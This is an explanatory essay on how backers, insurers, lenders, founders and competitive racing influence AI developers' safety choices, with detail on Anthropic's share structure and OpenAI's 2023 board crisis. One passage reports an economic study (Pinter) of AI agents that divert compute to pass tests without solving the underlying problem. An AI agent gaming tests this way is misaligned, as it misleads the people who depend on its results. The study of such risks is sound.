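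A reputation for safety also depends on talking about danger, which can put people off. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei's safety message had reassured corporate buyers but suggested that his constant warnings might be part of the industry's problem. Before Anthropic's listing, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that investors would demand a substantial discount if the company's warnings were true.

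### Which harms come back to the company

Self-interest best motivates developers to fix an error when a paying customer suffers from it and notices it. Many accuracy failures are of this kind, such as a program that crashes, and a developer that wants to keep its customers has a clear motive to fix them. It is harder to establish how much customer pressure improves accuracy.

A developer pays for only part of the damage its model's errors cause. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that rivals offer comparable terms. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, against which the big developers protect their customers.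 Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model, and an error costs it $20 million. Under such terms, it can recover at most $1 million. If it then leaves, the developer also loses $1 million a year in sales, but its total loss would reach $20 million only if the customer would otherwise have stayed another 19 years. CSIS adds that large buyers often accept these terms because only a handful of companies sell frontier models, which weakens the buyers' threat to leave.

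Other errors never lead to complaints to the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that draws a false conclusion about someone, who is harmed and may never learn why. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a good borrower, the borrower may lose a house, while the bank loses only a little interest.

Some customers also want protections that have little to do with the largest dangers. The Business Times column *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth* argues that companies need transparency and controls before they let an AI agent into their payroll or customer records, and that slowing frontier development would not by itself make them more willing to do so. A developer could satisfy all of these customers and still release a model that helped someone build a weapon.

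*Delegation Rights* (2026) uses an economic model to study AI agents that act for users on other companies' platforms. It finds that an agent's provider has too little reason to invest in safety when the platform or third parties bear some of the harm.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers agents that divert computing power from useful work, for example to pass a test without solving the underlying problem. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumes that this diversion raises the chance of an accident that destroys part of the economy's output.

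Markets restrain the agents to some extent in Pinter's model. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, so each remaining hour of useful computing earns more. An agent whose goals partly include its owner's profit then has more reason to do its job. But while investors consider what they would lose in an economy-wide accident, each ignores their own effect on its likelihood, since one firm's agents barely change it. Under the model's main assumptions, investors install too much AI, and people would be better off if everyone cut back slightly at once.

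Similarly, if all firms spend more on verifying their agents' work, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes some of the benefit. Moving money from new capacity to verification can still leave people better off. The results depend on the set-up, and the market can install too little AI in a version with two industries. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied that agents would divert relatively little, at least for now.

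### Investors who own a slice of everything

A large pension or index fund may own shares in thousands of companies, so it can lose money when one of them harms the others. Investors call such a fund a universal owner. Condon (2019) argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that diversified shareholders may in some circumstances steer a firm away from maximum profit. The standard example is climate change. A fund that owns shares in both oil and food companies might want the oil companies to cut emissions, even if that lowered their profits, because a hotter climate would hurt the food companies.

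Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer in the critics' version of the release example and 5% of every other company. An early release earns the developer's owners $3 billion on average, so the fund gains $0.15 billion. The release also causes $20 billion of expected harm to outsiders, and the fund would lose $1 billion if all of it fell on other companies. The fund should therefore prefer to wait if more than 15% of the harm falls on those companies. The actual share could be well below 100%, because some of the harm may be deaths and government spending, which would reduce the fund's value only indirectly.

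Whether the fund should prefer the release depends on its other holdings. An investor with 5% of the developer but only 0.5% of everything else would bear at most $0.1 billion of the harm and should prefer the release. But if the extra $5 billion came from rival developers, and the fund also owned 5% of them, it would gain nothing from the sales. It would still lose $0.1 billion on average from the risk to the developer, so it would want to wait even if no outsider could be hurt.

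Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, wants state-owned investment funds, public pensions and large endowments to act together on AI oversight. In Nepal News' *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026), he writes that these investors manage more than $75 trillion, and that for them "a calamitous failure anywhere leads to loss everywhere". He proposes that they give money only to firms and fund managers that meet agreed standards for overseeing AI, with independent safety audits required for companies in high-risk fields. His precedent is the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which big investors used to press American companies over their conduct in apartheid South Africa.

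Some investors already hold this view. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, calls itself a universal owner with a duty to act on AI's risks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that the biggest funds own both the AI developers and the companies now using their systems, so the funds can't hedge against AI that fails everywhere at once. The paper also finds, however, that capital "more often prices the speed" than the risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together 62 institutional investors and drew on 60 interviews for *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) because the field had paid little attention to what investors could do. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, noted that investors were largely absent from the UN's talks on AI governance.

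Index funds seldom act, partly because of cost. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, explains that they compete on low fees and have little to spend on influencing companies. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and saves its clients $1 billion, its own income rises by $500,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for many people who could judge whether a frontier model was safe. Rival funds would get the same benefit without paying, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

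A fund that tracks an index also can't threaten to sell a developer's shares in protest, because it has promised to hold the companies in that index. The same manager may run a technology fund whose clients would lose from a delay and a global fund whose clients would gain, and it owes a duty to both groups. Even a manager who wanted to act might have no power. Tallarita found that a founder or other main shareholder had a significant stake in half of the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500. At Anthropic the founders hold the deciding vote, and OpenAI isn't listed.

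One of Tallarita's objections, that investors discount distant harm, applies less to AI than to climate change. A fund that owned 1% of the economy would pay up to $777 million today to avoid $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year. At the 7% that share investors typically use, it would pay only $1.6 million. If the damage were five years away, as an AI accident might be, the fund would pay up to about $9.1 billion at 2% and $7.1 billion at 7%.

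Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, suggests asking whether a goal would improve the returns on the whole portfolio, and whether investors could achieve it. A safer release could pass the first test if the risk were large enough, but the second is harder to pass. Investors would also struggle to prove they had been right to demand a delay. In the release example, the early launch goes well 98 times out of 100, and in those cases the delay would seem to have cost the fund's clients money for nothing.

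### Insurers and lenders

An insurer collects a premium and pays when something goes wrong, so it profits when its customers are careful. American fire insurers founded the association that still writes model fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design. Insurers could also encourage AI developers to be careful by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them until they had run certain tests.

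Most insurers have so far moved to exclude the risk. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for business policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

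The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an AI exclusion for several types of policy, including those that protect directors and professionals. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to remove cover. Directors without insurance might take more care over AI, or they might avoid using it.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Some insurers may choose not to use the exclusions they file for. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion, and Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that some companies might prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard clauses, defended them, saying that insurers who couldn't exclude a risk might refuse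 to cover the customer at all.

Insurers have trouble pricing AI because they can't see how a customer uses it, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones. AI-related claims range from about 800 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from all customers cover the losses of a few, but a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

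Developers face the same shortage of insurance. OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million by October 2025, which would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion accident. Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both have explored setting up insurance subsidiaries, but these would keep the risk within the company and bring in no outside inspector.

The lack of insurance helps safety in one way, because owners must bear all of a moderate loss themselves. A fully insured company may grow careless, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

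A few insurers have begun to sell AI cover with conditions attached. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool, and underwriters at Beazley ask how a customer governs its AI before offering a policy. These products give companies a financial reason to care about accuracy, but payouts are capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so they do little about the largest accidents.

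Lenders can charge for risk without covering other people's losses. A lender that sees a 2% chance each year of losing its money needs about two percentage points of extra interest to break even. On $10 billion of debt, that costs the developer about $200 million a year, so tests that halved the risk would save it about $100 million a year. That saving is small compared with the $5 billion from an early release. Lenders could have more influence by writing safety conditions into the loan, especially if the developer needed to borrow again soon.

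### Audits as information for investors

Backers can reward a careful developer only if they can recognise one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares the problem to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad and so won't pay extra for quality. If one developer spends $1 billion on safety tests and a rival spends nothing but makes the same promises, investors may value them equally, leaving the careful one $1 billion worse off.

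*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' confidential records and systems as well as their public products. A developer that passed would find it easier to win government and business customers, and might raise money more cheaply. Insurers could offer better terms to companies that used its models. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain business from such audits, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

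The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, such as the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. The second gives auditors more confidential information and requires them to examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do that. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could see only what ordinary users could, and developers strongly influenced what evaluators tested and published.

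In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators better access, permanent and equal to an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators can warn but can't stop a release. They want developers to pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own inspectors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron and approved its books before both collapsed.

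Another weakness of voluntary audits is that careless developers can decline them while cautious ones pay for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation. They note that a serious accident can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did, even if other companies are safer. A backer with money in several developers, such as Amazon or Altimeter, has more reason than a single-company investor to insist that all of them take part.

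An accurate audit still wouldn't make every investor cautious. If auditors confirmed the 2% chance of disaster in the critics' example, the developer's owners would still expect to gain $3 billion by releasing the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when the harm to outsiders is large, liability rules must fix the incentive because disclosure won't. The audit would matter more to a fund that owned 5% of everything, which could see that the release might cost it up to $1 billion.

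## The view that founders and rivals set safety policy, not backers

A third view is that backers' wishes seldom affect safety policy, although the arguments that backers push for speed and that they gain from care both assume they do. In this view, founders decide how long to test a model and when to release it, based mostly on what rival developers are doing. The largest investors often have no vote. Even if all of a developer's investors wanted caution, its competitors might not wait.

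Anthropic is the strongest case for this view. Its founders hold the deciding vote, while its two largest outside shareholders cannot vote. When it dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, its leaders cited competition as a main reason.

### The racing argument

Suppose two developers have each finished training a model and can either complete several months of safety tests or release it now. Together they will earn $20 billion in profit from their customers. If both make the same choice, they split the customers evenly. If only one releases early, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. As in the critics' example, an early release also carries a 2% chance of destroying a $100 billion company, which costs its owners $2 billion on average.

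| | B finishes its tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | A earns $10 billion, B earns $10 billion | A earns $4 billion, B earns $14 billion |
| **A releases early** | A earns $14 billion, B earns $4 billion | A earns $8 billion, B earns $8 billion |

A earns more by releasing early whatever B does. If B waits, A earns $14 billion by releasing early and $10 billion by waiting. If B releases early, A earns $8 billion by doing the same and $4 billion by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release early and earn $8 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had waited. If each early release also causes $20 billion of expected harm to everyone else, the world gains $20 billion when both wait and loses $24 billion when both release early.

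No investor tells the founders in this example what to do. The table would look the same if they owned their companies outright. They could even not care about money, as long as each thought the world would be worse off with the other in the lead.

The table is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. Safety work slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster.

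Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions it might otherwise keep.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield suggested that one way to get developers to cooperate is to reduce what a careful developer loses when its rival cheats. Suppose customers were so loyal that a developer that waited while its rival rushed kept $9 billion of the $20 billion. The rival would earn $11 billion, minus $2 billion for the risk of an accident, but it would earn $10 billion if it waited too. If both were already rushing, each would earn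 $8 billion, and either could raise that to $9 billion by stopping. The commercial case for safety, if true, could therefore end the race without any agreement.

The argument also depends on how large the owners think the risk is. In the table, rushing earns a developer an extra $6 billion in sales whatever its rival does. Owners of a $100 billion company should therefore rush only if they put the chance of losing it below 6%.

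Rivals can take advantage of a developer's promise to finish testing whatever happens, so developers have written exceptions into their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had also warned that it might not adopt some protections unless others in the field did. Both companies made their policies depend partly on what rivals do, even though Google owns DeepMind outright and OpenAI raised its money from Microsoft and a range of investment funds. If backers were the main influence, the two companies' policies would probably differ more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers also read and copy each other's policies.

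### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company amended the prospectus on 2 November to add its third-quarter results but did not change the classes.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | When the right ends |
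|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Ordinary matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | No end date |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes | After fewer than three founders remain |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | The share becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
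| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | At the same time as Class F |

The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of ordinary matters "regardless of how they vote". Those matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

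The founders' voting company, Founder LLC, holds the only Class F share. The share's weight adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, however much new stock Anthropic issues. It carries no claim on profits, but the founders also own ordinary shares. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some options, or about 1.7 billion altogether, roughly a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg reports that the founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep their say over the deciding vote.

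Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so Dario Amodei can't direct the share alone, but any four of the seven can, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, and public investors could then decide a vote. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that the first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founders' share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the founders' share in a later draft.

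Class N shares pay the same as Class A shares but have no ordinary votes. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Amazon's first $8 billion of convertible notes were already converting into non-voting preferred stock before the listing. If Amazon or Google sold Class N shares to an outsider, the buyer could vote as a Class A shareholder, but Class A shareholders together can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes.

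Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has one Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Its power over the board dates from an earlier funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic phased in this power as time passed and the company raised more money.

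### Who can overrule whom

If every public shareholder wanted Anthropic to release a model and the founders wanted to wait, the shareholders would have to elect directors who agreed with them, because shareholders don't normally vote on releases. The trust picks four directors, and the founders' share determines who fills the other three seats. The shareholders would lose every election, and Amazon and Google couldn't vote in any of them. The public shareholders could sue if they thought the directors had ignored their interests, or sell their shares.

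Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a board seat that preferred shareholders filled, most recently with Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Earlier versions of the charter required either her approval or that of 61% of directors for matters in a private agreement. In the listed company, the founders and Class A shareholders elect all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so investors no longer have a seat of their own.

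Investors as a group also had a way to override the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers describe a supermajority of stockholders that could act as a check on the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fortune (2026) reports a paper's argument that this arrangement was better than OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a right of termination. Loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by early October 2026.

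A conflict between the founders and the trust is harder to resolve. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but its four directors could outvote the other three on the board, for example to delay a model or replace Amodei. The founders couldn't use their Class F share to remove those four directors.

However, if the founders and employees sided against the trust, as Tallarita imagines, they could legally overrule it, according to thezvi. Employees' Class E shares exist for votes on special matters like this, and employees get them almost entirely by pledging stock to charity. This rule may favour people who care about the mission, though they, like the founders, would still want a high share price for the sake of their charities.

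The trust has also been slow to use its powers. After a director resigned in May 2026, the trustees left one of their four board seats empty until at least October. During that time, the trust had chosen only three of the six directors, and the charter let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei would normally have decided any dispute that split the board evenly. The trustees could have changed that at any time by filling the seat.

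The founders' control can last for decades because the Class F share has no fixed end date. According to The Straits Times, founders can lose their place in Founder LLC by dying, leaving, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. The Los Angeles Times column gives about three years for the whole transition, twice as long.

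After that, Class A shareholders would decide ordinary matters and elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Public investors would therefore need several years to replace even the directors they could elect. Employees' special votes would end along with the founders' share, which would leave the trust more secure than it is now.

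### What the founders told investors

The founders warned buyers that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, and that this could reduce the value of Class A shares. They also said they might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. As an example, they cited their decision not to build image and video generators, which would have used computing power they wanted for research and safety.

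Image and video generation may have been easy for Anthropic to give up, since chips are expensive and the company sells mostly to businesses, which want code and documents more than pictures. Turning down something its main customers wanted would be more persuasive. Its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, comes closer to that, since businesses would have paid for it.

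newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's list of risks included the possibility that it could drift from its mission, and that the company named competitive pressure, departures of senior staff and its own rapid growth as possible causes. All three can happen without any instruction from an investor.

The Los Angeles Times columnist objects that public shareholders have no say, and asks what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders. Thezvi is more worried about the trustees, and calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government. Paul Christiano,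 a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

Anthropic could reply that trustees choose directors and give advice, so judgement matters more than technical expertise. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows an industry where companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it, but neither man is an AI specialist. If Anthropic's technical staff told them that a dangerous model was ready for release, it isn't clear who on the board or in the trust could spot the mistake.

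### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. More capable models needed stronger security and tighter controls on their use. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, and for more than two years it cited the promise as evidence that it would resist commercial pressure.

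In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained this promise. The new version separates the steps Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to do at least as much about safety as its competitors. It also said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

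Under its old policy, Anthropic had to ask only whether its safeguards were ready. Under the new one, it can decide that they aren't ready and continue anyway because a rival is ahead. In terms of the payoff table, it now promises to wait only when waiting would lose it little money. A developer whose lead is so long that a delay would cost it only $1 billion in sales should wait even without such a promise, if rushing carries a $2 billion risk to the company.

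Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors went ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most advanced models. It also said that tests couldn't yet show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

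Some of these reasons support the change better than others. If no company can achieve the strictest security on its own, a developer that promised to stop without it would have to stop permanently, so there was a case for rewriting the policy even without a race. Uncertainty about the tests is a weaker reason to relax the policy, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also take that as a reason to wait.

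The timing somewhat supports the idea that investors influenced the decision. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round from investors who were counting on rapid growth. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Razavi, the director investors had elected, had a vote. Kaplan denied that the company had given in to market incentives. He isn't a neutral witness, since his shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, although he has pledged to give most of them away.

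Other evidence also suggests that investors didn't drive the change. Neither Kaplan nor Anthropic's critics have produced a message, contract or witness showing that a backer asked for it. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing government business, whereas a company mainly trying to please investors would probably have accepted them. Anthropic's public reasons for the change also match the exceptions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made.

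The policy may soon face a harder test. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic once again had clearly the best model on the market. If Anthropic's leaders agreed that this put the company ahead in the race, one of the two conditions for a delay would be met. Only they can decide that, and they could reasonably say that a rival has something better that it hasn't released. Anthropic has also said it will unilaterally give outside evaluators more access, but thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out the rest of the September 2026 call to slow down unless the whole industry takes part.

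### The race runs on backers' money

The racing argument assumes that both developers can afford to race, but Anthropic's founders need other people's money to race. According to Augment, the company's spending commitments, about $895.4 billion by November, could grow by another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount.

Anthropic's third-quarter results show how expensive it is to keep up. Revenue rose by almost half from the previous quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic said the main causes were $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power booked years ahead, and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first prospectus and the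 amendment. Google supplies the chips as well as some of the capital. It agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes while regulators were reviewing the prospectus, and the chip maker Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion, according to Legal 500.

Backers without a vote can also influence a developer by choosing whom to fund. If the developers in the payoff table had to raise money every year, one that waited while its rival rushed would have $4 billion in profits to show investors, against the rival's $14 billion. Investors would offer the rival more money without needing to mention safety, and after a few rounds most of the surviving founders would be people who were willing to race. Founders can therefore be sincere when they say they make their own decisions, even though investors strongly influenced which founders were still there.

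Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and expires 30 months after the listing, according to capefearadvisors. The funding is conditional on a delivery schedule that Amazon itself must meet, so Anthropic can borrow more as it gets more chips, whether or not its safety work has kept up.

The founders still have power, because voting rights protect them from being replaced and cash protects them from having to ask for money. Anthropic currently has both, which makes it a better test of founders' intentions than most developers. Thezvi's reading of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

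Backers who own shares in several developers have a reason to stop the race, since they lose when everybody rushes, but they may gain even more if only one company rushes. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and roughly 5% of OpenAI. In the payoff table, its share of the profits would be about $2.0 billion if both companies waited and $1.6 billion if both released early. It would be about $2.3 billion if Anthropic, in which Amazon has the larger stake, released early and OpenAI waited. Amazon also sells computing power to both companies, and it sells more when they are racing.

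## How OpenAI's funding terms changed who controls it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, and restructured in 2019 and 2025 so it could raise money. The nonprofit kept formal control both times. In November 2023 its board used that control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

Much of the public evidence about Microsoft's part in these events comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in the case. Musk's side selected those exhibits to support his claims, so they probably make Microsoft look more domineering than a complete set would.

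### The capped-profit company

Microsoft was a reluctant backer at first. In 2017 its cloud executives turned down OpenAI's request for a large amount of computing power because of the cost, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. He changed his mind in 2019, writing in an email that comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's had left him "very, very worried". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal.

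In the same year, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn from it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the limit at 100 times the original investment, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion and made $150 billion would have kept $100 billion and given up the other $50 billion. Hood thought the cap was a weak restraint. She wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she expected Microsoft to earn far more from renting out computing power.

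A cap of this kind can change how much risk an investor wants. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further growth but can still lose the stake in an accident, so they should become as cautious as a lender. An investor far below the cap, as every investor was in 2019, has the same reasons to favour a risky launch as an ordinary shareholder.

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to add another billion, in return for exclusive cloud rights and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology. It also gained approval rights over what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from a majority of investors, weighted by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could go ahead without it. The reported list didn't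 include appointing directors or testing and releasing models, but the approval right over restructuring gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position six years later.

### A revenue target

Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to another $2 billion. During the negotiations Altman told its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important for securing Microsoft's continued investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business with large companies. Microsoft invested the $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

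Murati's testimony is some of the most direct evidence that a backer pressed a developer for growth. But the pressure reached her through Altman, who also wanted revenue and may have used Microsoft as a reason to demand it. A revenue target makes delays harder on the people who have to meet it, though it doesn't by itself shorten a safety test.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo made the decision. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit the company within hours.

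The announcement gave no examples, but one came out later in testimony in Musk's case. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

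This complaint matters for safety because directors can't question a release they haven't heard about. But it concerned candour and wasn't an attempt to stop a particular model, so the crisis is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board tried to block a dangerous release.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors didn't consult it. Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. By Friday night the head of research and several colleagues had resigned, and Scott later wrote that a "whole horde" of employees were promising to do the same.

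On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a plan drawn up by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which it could register on Monday morning and then fund. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's team and match their pay and unvested shares. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion.

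On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team. Most of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned on Tuesday night with a new board, and three of the four directors who had fired him left.

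### Why the board gave way

People were already resigning from OpenAI before Microsoft offered them anything, so Microsoft didn't start the revolt. But its offer made leaving much cheaper. Employees who quit normally lose any promised shares that haven't yet vested, and Microsoft was prepared to replace those shares. Because employees had equally well-paid jobs waiting, directors had more reason to believe their threats to resign.

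Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made the staff's threat to move there more serious. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft had the rights it needed to carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. With the staff, the technology and the computers, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house and left the nonprofit in control of an almost empty company. If the staff had not joined Microsoft, it would have had the models but fewer people who knew how to improve them, and the staff would have needed another employer with enough chips and had to start again on new models.

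*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* could only speculate that staff and a supplier with a share in future profits had combined against OpenAI's board. The messages support that account of how the pressure worked, but they are less clear about why employees signed the letter. Their shares would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry with a board that had explained so little.

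Other investors had money at stake too. Thrive Capital, a venture fund that had been preparing to buy shares from employees, reportedly joined other investors in pressing for Altman's return. Thrive's influence is harder to judge than Microsoft's because Musk did not sue Thrive and the released messages come mostly from Microsoft.

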